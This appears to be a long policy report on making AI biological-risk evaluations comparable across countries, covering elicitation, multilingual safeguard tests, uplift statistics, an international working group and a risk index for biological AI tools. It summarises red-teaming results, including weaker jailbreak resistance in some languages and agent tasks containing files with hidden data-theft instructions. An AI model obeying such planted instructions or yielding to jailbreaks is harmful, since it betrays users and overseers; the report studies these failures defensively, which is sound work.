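To make results comparable, the document separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria, instructions and graders for every model. Otherwise an apparent difference between two models may come from the graders. Prompts and settings depend on the aim. If evaluators want to see how models respond to the same prompt, they should keep everything constant. If they want to know the most each model can do, they may fit prompts and settings to each one, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look incapable. Tests for dangerous biological abilities usually have this second aim, since an attacker can also keep trying until a prompt works.

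By this rule, the institutes in the pilot should all have used the same software to extract the mathematics answers, because extraction was part of the scoring. The Americans' extra work on the reading test was legitimate if they wanted to measure the model's best performance. It would mislead only readers who assumed that the three scores were directly comparable.

The July 2025 exercise supports choosing settings separately for each model. Evaluators varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, on tests of cybersecurity skill. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Testing both at the same high temperature would have understated the first model's ability.

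Evaluators who refine a prompt on the same questions they use for the final score will get an inflated result. The best-practice document therefore recommends using two to five questions to explore the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the total to refine prompts and the remaining 20–30% to calculate the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If an evaluator kept a quarter of the Virology Capabilities Test's 322 questions for the final score, a result of 52% would have a margin of about 11 points either way, instead of 5.5 for the full test. The document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more, but that number is hard to increase when specialist questions are scarce.

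Fitting prompts also makes it harder for countries to share a threshold. There is no natural point at which an evaluator has tried hard enough, so an institute with more staff and computing power will often get a higher score from the same model. Even if two countries used the same questions, graders and threshold, the one that made less effort would in practice have the laxer rule. The document asks evaluators to record what they changed and why, which at least makes unequal effort visible. In the pilot, members also reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies. But for a shared threshold to mean the same thing in every country, governments would need to agree on a minimum amount of effort, which the document does not set.

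### Safeguards in different languages

Consistent scoring is also harder when the answers are in several languages. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards). Another AI model rated the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the ratings.

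*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models tested gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. The large exceptions included jailbreaking, where acceptable answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili fell to about 50% for at least one model, and privacy, where English did worse than several other languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in one category, so a government could not assume that a language was safe or unsafe for AI models in general.

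The judge model used the same criteria in every language, but its accuracy varied. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on less than about 5% in four of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them. Using the same scoring software for every language can therefore hide real differences between languages or show differences that do not exist.

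The July 2025 exercise was harder to translate because it tested AI agents, which had to use simulated tools such as email and file search. Two agents attempted the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to steal data. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model.

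These results are weak evidence about any one language. A difference of two percentage points amounts to three tasks, and each result comes from a single run. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. On some harmless tasks, an agent also failed the safety test if it could not operate the tools, so the scores do not separate incompetence from unsafe behaviour. The two judge models disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language, most often for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

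Members did not always run the tests in their own languages. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the scoring tools in every exercise. Kenya translated and annotated Swahili and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them. Reviewers who can recognise a bad score in Swahili had little control over the scoring software. Money alone does not explain this division, because the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise are Kenya and Canada, a wealthy country. The reports do not show whether either country preferred its role.

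### When a translated test gives a lower score

A test has measurement equivalence if equal ability yields equal scores in every language. Suppose an institute translates 100 questions about solving laboratory problems from English into Indonesian, and a model gets 70 right in English and 60 in Indonesian. The model may be worse at the subject in Indonesian, or the translation may have made the questions harder. If the country requires extra safeguards for models that score 60 or higher, one more badly translated question could lower the score to 59, and the safeguards would no longer apply even though the model is just as dangerous.

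The evaluators can first check whether the drop is larger than chance would explain. Because both versions contain the same questions, the evaluators can count how many results changed. For example, the model might miss 14 questions it had answered correctly in English and correctly answer 4 it had missed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. If the model instead lost 25 and gained 15, the score would also fall by ten, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Repeated runs would help show whether the drop is due to chance.

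Bilingual graders can then mark both sets of answers. If they find that the automatic judge wrongly rejected four Indonesian answers and made no other mistakes, the Indonesian score rises to 64 and the drop shrinks to six points.

If the grading is sound, specialists who read both languages should compare the questions. If the model loses marks mainly on a few questions, the translation is probably at fault, perhaps because a technical term has two meanings in Indonesian. The evaluators can fix those questions or remove them from both versions. A model that is weaker in Indonesian would more likely lose marks throughout the test, especially on questions near the limit of its ability.

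This comparison cannot detect a translation that makes every question slightly harder. In item response theory, which RAND applied to biology benchmarks, the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, θ − b. In the simplest case, where all questions are equally difficult and the discrimination parameter a is 1, a score of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85 and a score of 60% to a gap of 0.41. The score falls by the same ten points whether the model's ability drops by 0.44 or every question becomes 0.44 harder. Collecting more answers from the same model would not show which of these had happened.

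The evaluators therefore need to test people they know to be equally able in both languages. Bilingual specialists could answer half the questions in English and the other half in Indonesian, with the halves varied between people. If they score 45% in both languages, the translation is probably fair and the model is weaker in Indonesian. If they score 45% in English but 35% in Indonesian, the translation explains almost all of the model's drop. This evidence is imperfect because specialists who trained in English may not know the Indonesian terms. Other AI models would be a worse comparison, since many learned mostly from English text and could all do worse in Indonesian for the same reason.

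None of the joint exercises compared the languages this way. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other-language verdicts to differences in the models' answers rather than to the reviewers' subjectivity. Translation could still have caused some of those differences, because a distorted question can also produce a different answer. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence would be difficult to achieve even if evaluators rewrote every prompt from scratch for each language.

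For example, the Canadian team working on Cantonese translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts then no longer worked as tests of malicious use, because the change of setting had changed what counted as harm.

Safeguard evaluations can also mislead because a model that does not understand a harmful request may give a useless answer that looks like caution. Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. A model could therefore seem safe in one of these languages because its language skills are poor, and become more dangerous as they improve.

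### What is missing for biology

The best-practice document applies most directly to biology benchmarks that software can grade, such as multiple-choice tests of laboratory knowledge. It concerns language models, so tests of biological AI models fall outside it. It also excludes several subjects that a government would need in order to judge biological risk:

- Interpretation of results. The document gives countries no help in settling disagreements about what a score means.
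- Safeguard tests. Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on or off, but the document does not explain how to test whether they would stop a determined attacker.
- Agentic tests. These would include an AI agent that operates a biological AI model for a user. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will give agents particular attention in their next guidance.
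- Uplift studies. The document refers evaluators to guidance from RAND and offers no common design for trials like the one by Hong and colleagues.

Assessments by subject experts and developing new tests are also out of scope, although biology evaluators need new questions as models approach the maximum score on old benchmarks.

The Network's closest approach to testing biology is MMMLU, the general-knowledge exam in its pilot. The exam covers 57 subjects, including virology, and its translations include Indonesian. Llama 3.1 scored highest in English and much lower in Swahili and Yoruba. But the exam tests academic knowledge rather than the ability to help with a harmful project, and the pilot report gives no separate biology score.

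Malay is the only Southeast Asian language in the later exercises, and members tested it only in February 2025. The models sometimes mixed it with similar languages, or gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. If they did the same with biological requests, an English test would overstate how well their safeguards protect people in Malaysia. That remains a guess, because the February results varied too much between kinds of harm to predict how a model would handle a question about pathogens. For example, safeguards against intellectual property violations were strong in most languages, while those against jailbreaking were weak.

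A joint biology exercise would also be harder to organise. Members published the prompts from the February 2025 exercise online, which they could not safely do with hazardous biology questions. Translators would need specialist knowledge and permission to see the material. The three institutes in the pilot found their scoring error by reading one another's transcripts, and in biology those transcripts might contain dangerous answers. Members could start with harmless biology questions, measure how scores change between languages, and then run the hazardous questions separately. They would still have to check that a translation method that worked for the first set also worked for the second.

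## The working group of Chinese, European, British and American evaluators

Chinese evaluators are not part of the AAIMES Network, but some meet Western evaluators in the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice ("AIxBio" refers to the overlap of AI and biology). NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in China and Singapore, launched the group in August 2026, and SecureBio advises it on technical matters. The participants work for organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run biological capability evaluations. NTI says evaluators in these places have developed their methods in parallel with little technical exchange, so their findings about the same model can look inconsistent.

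The group studies evaluations that others have published and plans to write voluntary guidance for developers and governments. Unlike the AAIMES Network, it runs no tests. It covers only the risk of deliberate misuse, whether of general-purpose AI models, biological AI models or the two used together.

### A forerunner from December 2025

Organisations from rival countries had already agreed on a more general text, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which lists 20 measures. INHR, which is based in Geneva and the United States, endorsed it along with 13 other organisations. These include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and Concordia AI in China, St Petersburg State University in Russia, and the United Services Institution of India. Others are from Britain, Poland, Switzerland and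 Guinea.

The recommendations came from a dialogue on military AI that INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, whose members took part as individuals and did not speak for their governments.

Several of the measures concern evaluation. INHR wants governments to make the most important safety evaluations routine, and to run or oversee red-team exercises themselves. Governments should start with harms that could have a global impact. If confirming a danger in the laboratory could create something dangerous, testers should use safe substitutes instead. They should also assess AI models together with the robots and tools that people connect to them. Each government should name an agency as the technical contact for other governments.

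The glossary shows that these organisations can share a vocabulary. Chinese, Russian and Indian institutions accepted its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which is adapted from the EU's AI Act. But the recommendations do not specify a test, score or required response, or define "capabilities of concern", so officials in Beijing and Washington could both follow them and still run tests with nothing in common.

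### Four lines of work

The working group takes on the technical detail that the recommendations left out. NTI divides the work into four parts:

- Comparability. The group will identify which parts of two evaluations must be the same before anyone compares the results, and which may differ if the reports disclose them.
- Relevance to risk. It will match the abilities that evaluations measure to published threat models. It will separate cases in which AI helps a less skilled person from those in which it extends what a skilled person can do.
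- Validation. It will examine whether published tests measure the intended ability, give stable scores across runs and graders, and still tell models apart, which many biology tasks no longer do, as Ellison and colleagues found.
- Use in decisions. It will specify what further evidence an organisation needs before it uses a finding to change safeguards, access or a release.

Work from China and the United States shows why matching abilities to threat models needs attention. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a Chinese technical report, analyses risk by environment, threat source and capability. This is close to NTI's list of threat actor, deployment environment and pathway to harm. The Chinese report introduces threat sources as the people who might misuse a model, but then lists three scenarios: easier access to known biological agents, more harmful versions of existing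 ones, and faster development of new ones. An American reader who took "threat source" to mean "threat actor" would expect types of attacker, which the list doesn't include.

The Chinese evaluators also did not test how language models use biological tools, because no standard benchmark existed. About a year later, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on this in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* The agents could manage initial interactions with the tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. If each team had published only an overall verdict, readers might have thought the teams disagreed about how dangerous AI models were, when they had tested different abilities.

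The group plans four initial products: a research agenda, a taxonomy, a reporting template and an exercise in interpreting results. The taxonomy builds on the Frontier Model Forum's classification by method and domain, and adds what each kind of finding can establish. The template overlaps with STREAM, but it includes a field for the decision that an evaluation is meant to inform. NTI and Concordia AI convene the group through the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's web page for the forum, *AIxBio Global Forum*, lists no publications from the group, but it does not yet mention the group either, so it may be out of date.

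### What must match before two results can be compared

A score describes how a particular system performed under a particular procedure. NTI lists what belongs to each.

| System configuration | Evaluation procedure |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | The tasks |
| System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question | The evaluators' access to the system |
| Inference settings, such as reasoning effort | The resources available for elicitation |
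| Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act in several steps | The scoring method |
| Tools | The baseline for comparison |
| Safeguards | |

A change to any of these can alter the score even though the developer has released no new model. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate work a model does before it answers. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time at "high" effort. It completes the whole task 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If "max" effort gives the model room to check its work and raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the task 77% of the time. A reader who did not know the settings would probably credit the 18-point gain to a better model.

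Readers cannot correct for a missing reasoning-effort setting by adding a few points to a score, because more effort does not always improve performance. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment outside biology that varied reasoning effort for two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both did more work as effort rose, with their programs typically growing from 165 and 127 lines at low effort to about 260 at maximum effort. But performance improved only on some measures. The correlation between the amount of text an agent processed and its performance was weak for Claude Code (0.28) and practically zero for Codex (0.01).

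Time limits are just as hard to compare. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave an agent 5, 10 or 20 minutes to solve a task with the help of specialist models. It also varied whether the agent reasoned and whether it could see its earlier reasoning at later steps. Running code took up most of the time, so two institutes could both report a ten-minute limit even though the agent could do more at the one with faster computers.

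In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw on their own evaluations of agents that carry out multi-step scientific tasks. They conclude that what a result implies about risk depends on how evaluators defined, designed, ran, scored and documented the test, and that evaluators often leave these choices unstated. Lee and colleagues, for example, defined their evaluation as a test of choosing and operating biological tools. A good score does not show that an agent could design something dangerous, and they recommend separate tests for that.

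Design choices can even affect whether a model answers a question. *Same Biology, Different Scores* reports that models refused some questions when they had access to tools but answered them without tools. Coding tools could also worsen performance on tasks that depended mostly on reasoning. An institute that added tools to measure a model's full capability might therefore underestimate it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues built BioSecBench-Function, a set of 111 tasks in which AI agents work out biological function from real experimental data. They graded the answers against known results using fixed rules, so two institutes that used these rules should give the same answer the same score. The institutes would still have to report which tools and settings the agents had.

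How closely test conditions must match depends on the claim. Suppose a British institute tests one model with tools at maximum effort, and it scores 70%. A Chinese institute gives the same tasks to another model without tools at high effort, and it scores 60%. Readers can compare the two systems as tested, but not the models themselves, because the tools or the extra effort could account for the ten-point difference. To compare the models, someone would have to test the second one with the same tools and effort. The working group intends to identify additional studies of this kind where the published evidence is not enough.

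### Full reports on two different tests

Good reporting can show that two evaluators used different systems or procedures, but not that their tests measure the same ability, which researchers call a construct.

Both institutes could publish tests of "experimental troubleshooting", report every detail, and still measure different abilities. The Chinese test might consist of multiple-choice questions about written accounts of failed experiments, while the British test might require an AI agent to find the fault in a simulated laboratory by deciding which measurements to make next. If the same system scored 70% on the first and 40% on the second, the British test might be a harder measure of the same ability. The gap could also arise because a model can pass the Chinese test by recognising familiar mistakes, whereas the British test also requires planning. If planning an investigation is the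 step that would stop an attacker, the British score is the relevant one.

To find out, evaluators could give both tests to many systems and see whether the scores rise and fall together. Even a close match could be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Over two years of releases, for example, troubleshooting scores would probably rise along with French grammar scores. Comparing models of similar general ability would be more informative, as would making a change that should affect only one of the tests, such as giving the agent help with planning. Evaluators could also check which test better predicts the results of uplift studies. NTI lists the relation between capability scores and uplift as a question for the research agenda, but studying it will be expensive because each uplift study provides only a few points of comparison.

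Validation becomes harder as models improve. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that most benchmarks rely on experts for the correct answers, and that experts cannot supply them once AI systems know more than they do. Experiments can sometimes supply the answers instead. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI evaluation in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the correct answers come from the laboratory and the model cannot have read them. With only 21 results, though, the score will be imprecise.

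### When a low score is evidence of inability

A low score helps to rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the elicitation was adequate. Some invented numbers show how much NTI's two conditions matter. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot help with a certain kind of task. A model that cannot do so gets a low score 95% of the time. On a sensitive test with thorough elicitation, a capable model gets a low score only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is capable after a low score is

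0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%.

Now suppose the evaluators tried only one prompt, so that even a capable model would get a low score 70% of the time. The same calculation gives 42%. The official has learned very little, although the score and report may look just as convincing.

Evaluators can check a test's sensitivity by giving it to people known to have the ability. If these specialists fail, the test may be measuring something else, as when biologists lost marks on ABC-Bench because of programming errors. To elicit a model's best performance, evaluators can keep improving the prompts and tools until the score stops rising, and report what they tried. They need to treat refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to. According to *Same Biology, Different Scores*, standard multiple-choice benchmarks do not distinguish refusal from inability.

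### One finding, three decisions

Evaluators who accept the same result may still recommend different actions. In the working group's planned exercise, participants will take one published or hypothetical finding and decide what it implies for safeguards, deployment and release under stated assumptions. The organisers will then try to trace differences in their answers to how they interpret the evidence, their assumptions about threats and deployment, or their thresholds and decision rules.

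Suppose the finding comes from an uplift study in which 100 novices each attempt one task. Of the 50 with an AI system, 15 succeed (30%), compared with 10 of the 50 without it (20%), a ratio of 1.5. Body A acts on the finding because it requires extra safeguards at a ratio of 1.25, while Body B does not because it requires them only at 2. Body C is mainly worried about trained biologists and doubts that results from novices reveal much about them, so it asks for another study.

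The ratio itself is uncertain. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

exp(ln 1.5 ± 1.96 × √(1/15 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50)),

which gives a range from about 0.75 to 3.0. The true ratio could be below A's threshold or above B's, and the AI system might not help at all. A larger study could settle this. If it found a ratio clearly above 2, A and B would both act, and if it found one clearly below 1.25, neither would. They could make the same decision without ever agreeing on a threshold.

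But if the larger study had 1,000 people in each group and confirmed the original percentages, the range would narrow to between 1.28 and 1.75. A would then be confident that the ratio exceeded its threshold, and B would be equally confident that it did not reach 2, so they would still disagree. The study would also need about 13 times as many participants as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

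Whether A and B could still agree depends on why they chose their thresholds. B may have chosen 2 because it expects extra safeguards to block a lot of useful research. If so, a study of how often those safeguards block legitimate requests could change its mind. But if the two bodies agree on how much research the safeguards would block and how much harm is likely, and differ only in how much risk they will accept, no experiment can settle their disagreement.

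Researchers could settle part of C's objection by repeating the study with trained biologists. They might find that 60% succeed with AI and 55% without, a ratio of only 1.09. C would then know that the first result did not carry over to the people it worries about. A could reply that it worries about novices. Past cases and intelligence reports may help show which kind of attacker is more likely, but biological attacks are rare and governments may not share what they know.

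The organisers could separate these causes by fixing one assumption at a time. They might first tell everyone to treat the true ratio as exactly 1.5. If A and B still differ, uncertainty about the result is not the reason. They could then tell C to assume that the participants resemble likely attackers. If C now acts, the threat model explains C's earlier answer. If C still does nothing, it probably has a high threshold as well, which its doubts about the participants had hidden. The answers would be hypothetical, and an organisation might decide differently with a real product about to launch.

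### Limits and the reasons for them

The group may discuss only lawfully public information. Participants may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished data or biological protocols. NTI wants to avoid spreading anything that could make misuse easier, and participants must also obey the law and their employers' policies. The rule probably makes it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, given export controls and secrecy laws.

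It also rules out exchanging unpublished code and transcripts, which is how members of the AAIMES Network explained their conflicting mathematics scores. The working group can say that two published results conflict and suggest a study, but someone else would have to run it. Its guidance could also fall behind practice as developers turn to private tests. Bio-Probe uses unpublished data, and Turner describes another internal OpenAI evaluation, EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can develop new methods in computational biology. The group can discuss OpenAI's public descriptions of these tests but cannot examine their unpublished questions or data.

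NTI does not publish the group's membership, and participants must not reveal who said what. This should make it easier for them to speak candidly about the weaknesses of their methods, and may protect some from criticism at home for working with foreign evaluators. But outsiders cannot tell whether government institutes or leading developers take part, or whether people who recommend a test also built it.

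SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, after an earlier award from America's CAISI. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on the test of whether AI agents can rebuild biological tools. One adviser has therefore worked on tests for governments in three of the group's four jurisdictions. This could make the governments' results easier to compare, but it could also spread the same blind spots, and the group may have to judge methods that SecureBio designed. NTI could help readers take such interests into account by naming the participating organisations while keeping individual remarks confidential. Its AIxBio Global Forum already names members who agree to be named.

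The group is limited to four jurisdictions for practical reasons: NTI calls them the principal places where much of this work is under way, and a small group of practitioners can go into more detail than a large assembly. But evaluators elsewhere will have little influence on the first drafts. The wider Forum has members from India, Singapore, Nigeria and Jordan, and NTI says its working groups share their products with the full Forum for discussion. Those members could comment on a template, but only after evaluators from the four jurisdictions had chosen its fields. The December 2025 recommendations had broader support, including from Russia, India and Guinea, but required much less technical agreement.

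The group cannot certify an evaluation, audit a company's safety policy or decide whether a model is safe to release. Certification would require private evidence that the group refuses to handle, and would make participants judge their competitors or clients. The limit also fits the Forum's original design. NTI's *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals White Paper* (2024) recommended that the Forum operate like independent bodies such as the World Economic Forum, and develop practical tools while it worked towards international norms. It acknowledged that an independent organisation may have limited reach without official ties to the United Nations or similar bodies.

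The reporting template will be voluntary, and the group cannot penalise developers that leave it incomplete. Reuel and colleagues found that developers seldom adopt reporting forms they must fill in by hand. The template is therefore more likely to spread if governments require its fields in the evaluations they commission, as the European Commission could do in its contract with SecureBio's consortium.

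## A common risk index for specialized biological AI tools

STREAM and the AAIMES Network's guidance suit models that answer questions in words. Most biological AI models instead take an input such as a protein or gene sequence and return another sequence, a structure or a number. Testers cannot give these models the Virology Capabilities Test or count their refusals, and a few government institutes could not examine so many models one by one. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience therefore built the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which rates tools from many countries on a single scale without testing their outputs.

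### Where the models come from

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a survey of 1,196 AI models in biology, released since about September 2024. Most are specialized, though the count includes leading language models. The United States and China produced the majority, and Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland had much smaller shares. Of the 865 models with data on the organisations behind them, 249 (29%) came from international collaborations. The true share is probably higher, because Epoch assigns each organisation to the country where it is headquartered. A law that covers only developers in one country would have to settle who is responsible for models developed across borders.

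Universities publish most of the models, although companies are more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable. The survey captures little of what drug companies build for themselves. Developers publish the code needed to run 58% of the models, the training data for 46% and the weights for 23%. Only 3.8% are available solely through an interface the developer controls.

Few of these developers report any check for misuse. The survey found documented safeguards for 95% of the leading language models, but for only 1.4% of the other models. About 30 models (2.5%) have a documented risk assessment from before release, and 60% of those are language models, which leaves about a dozen others. Some developers may have run checks that their papers don't mention. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a separate study that similarly found that only 3% of 375 biological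 AI tools had any safeguards.

Governments often use computing power to decide which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny, but this works badly in biology. As Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, an American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power.

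### How the index selects and scores tools

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method in six steps. The team began by defining eight categories:

- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- viral vector design (vectors carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy)
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
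- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The team then collected 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. It shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and picked 57 of them for close study, aiming for a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. The 57 came from 24 countries, and most had appeared in the previous 18 months.

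The fourth step was a survey of when and where tools appeared and which stages on the path to harm they could assist. The team then rated each finalist on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into a composite score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 "Red" tools of high concern, 15 "Amber" tools that warrant case-by-case follow-up, and 29 that need no immediate action.

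Official reports now repeat the figure of 23%, or 13 out of 57 tools. It doesn't mean that 23% of biological AI tools are dangerous, because the team chose the 57 for their advanced capabilities and variety, and did not closely study 310 tools on the shortlist. The numbers are also small. Eight of the 13 most worrying tools (61.5%) were found to be fully open-source, and if one of the eight turned out to be restricted, the share would fall to 54%. A Red rating also doesn't establish that a tool works as feared. Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-team exercises for priority tools, so the index is mainly useful for helping governments decide which tools to examine first.

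A list of this kind goes out of date quickly, so RAND is developing a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. Automated searches will look for new tools, and a specialized language model will use their technical descriptions to sort the tools for expert review. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools and find voluntary safeguards, though it won't serve as a safety certificate.

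### Scoring an invented tool

This example uses an invented scale and rule for combining scores, not those of the index. A university releases a model that predicts how changes to a protein affect its behaviour. Assessors rate the model from 1 to 5 on misuse-relevant capability, on maturity (how finished and usable it is) and on availability. They average maturity and availability, then multiply the result by capability to get a composite score. A score of 15 or more is Red, and a score from 8 up to 15 is Amber.

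| Case | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Composite | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as released | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Red |
| The same model, open only to approved researchers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Amber |
| The released model, rated by a less worried assessor | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Amber |
| A popular tool with little potential for misuse | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | No immediate action |

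Two countries could agree on every rating and still rank the tools differently if they combined the ratings differently. If the assessors added the two numbers instead of multiplying them, the popular tool would score 6 (1 + 5), the same as the far more capable model with restricted access (4 + 2).

A tool's class can also change even if the tool stays the same. Zakaria warns against treating technical complexity as a safeguard, because general-purpose AI models can help people use difficult tools. If AI agents could run the university's model for anyone who asked, assessors might raise its maturity score from 3 to 5. Even the less worried assessor would then rate it Red (3 × 5 = 15).

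### Expert assessment or direct testing

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience deliberately chose expert judgement. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue that biological tools differ too much for one set of tests. A test built for a protein design tool is useless for a genome assembly tool, which designs no proteins, and testers need different expertise to get the best performance from each.

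Testing only the riskiest tools would require a government to identify them, which Smith and colleagues doubt anyone can yet do. Computing power is a poor guide to risk, and so is the developer's identity, because advanced tools come from many universities and companies. It is also unclear which step toward a biological weapon most limits attackers, and the answer may differ between poorly and well-resourced groups. An assessment based on published literature and expert interviews costs less than testing, so it can cover many more tools. If it identifies a risky type of tool, specialists can probe a few examples and turn their findings into an automated test.

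Pannu and colleagues want standardized tests of "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that have legitimate uses but could also enable serious harm. They would start with those that could contribute to a pandemic, such as greatly simplifying the creation of new pathogen variants. They object to methods that rely heavily on human judgement mainly because the results may be subjective and inconsistent. They also oppose building tests around lists of dangerous pathogens. Such lists give clear rules but can miss a model that adds a dangerous trait to an unlisted organism.

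The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the American government, suggests starting with the benchmarks that developers already use to show that their models work. Some of these could double as safety tests with little extra work. The developers of ESM3, a protein language model, used an existing benchmark on how mutations affect proteins to compare a version trained without data on potentially concerning viruses with one trained with those data. The version without the data did worse on viral proteins but kept most of its performance on others. This is good evidence that leaving out data can weaken a specific ability. It is weaker evidence about whether the fuller version could help anyone cause harm, since predicting the effects of known mutations is only part of designing something new.

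Scientists usually have to make a new design in a laboratory to find out whether it works, but testing a dangerous design could cause an accident or show others what to do. Pannu and colleagues and the Johns Hopkins Center therefore recommend proxies, such as testing designs on a harmless microbe. The Center also advises against red-team exercises that try to draw a dangerous ability out of a biological AI model, because the model might produce a new harmful design. But proxies bring back the problem of construct validity, because a model might do well with a harmless microbe and badly with a dangerous one, or the reverse. Checking this directly would require the experiment that the proxy was meant to avoid.

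The two camps disagree less than the title of Smith and colleagues' essay suggests. The Johns Hopkins Center endorses using reviews like theirs to screen for models that need testing, and Smith and colleagues accept tests for high-risk types when the literature and experts can't settle the matter. They disagree about how much to build in advance. The Center wants a ready-made set of tests that any developer could run, while Smith and colleagues would wait for an assessment to show that a test was worth its cost and hazards.

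### Using either method in several countries

Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index, merging the two kinds of pathogen prediction and adding general-purpose models and research agents. This makes the two surveys easier to compare than if their categories had been developed independently, but their totals for a category may still differ because of differences in how the category is defined.

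Ratings are harder to share than categories. Panels in two countries could read the same papers and disagree about what a tool makes possible. Zakaria's presentation gives no measure of agreement between assessors, but researchers could obtain one by having two panels score the same tools separately. Suppose each panel placed 13 of the 57 finalists in Red, 15 in Amber and 29 in the lowest class. Panels that sorted the tools at random in those proportions would still agree on about 38% of them, since

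(13/57)² + (15/57)² + (29/57)² ≈ 0.38.

If the real panels agreed on 40 of the 57 tools (70%), their Cohen's kappa would be (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52, only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The panels would also need to look at where they disagreed, because a tool that one rates Red and the other considers harmless is a bigger problem than a dispute over Amber.

Published classifications already look inconsistent in one area. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon paper by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), reports that protein engineering has more Red tools, those in need of immediate action, than any other category in the index. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rates protein design as a moderate risk, and as a leading concern only where users can also have the designs made. Both could be right, because protein engineering is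 one of the largest categories and could contain the most Red tools even if its typical tool is no riskier than those in other categories. But an official who saw only the two labels would not know whether to worry about protein engineering tools.

Direct tests avoid much of this, because two institutes that run the same model on the same data with the same code should get nearly the same score. Running an existing benchmark would also be fairly cheap, since most models in Epoch AI's survey are small by current standards. The main expense is building tests for many types of model and keeping them up to date. Until someone does that work, other countries have nothing to adopt. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chinese evaluators left out both biological foundation models and tool use because standardized benchmarks were lacking.

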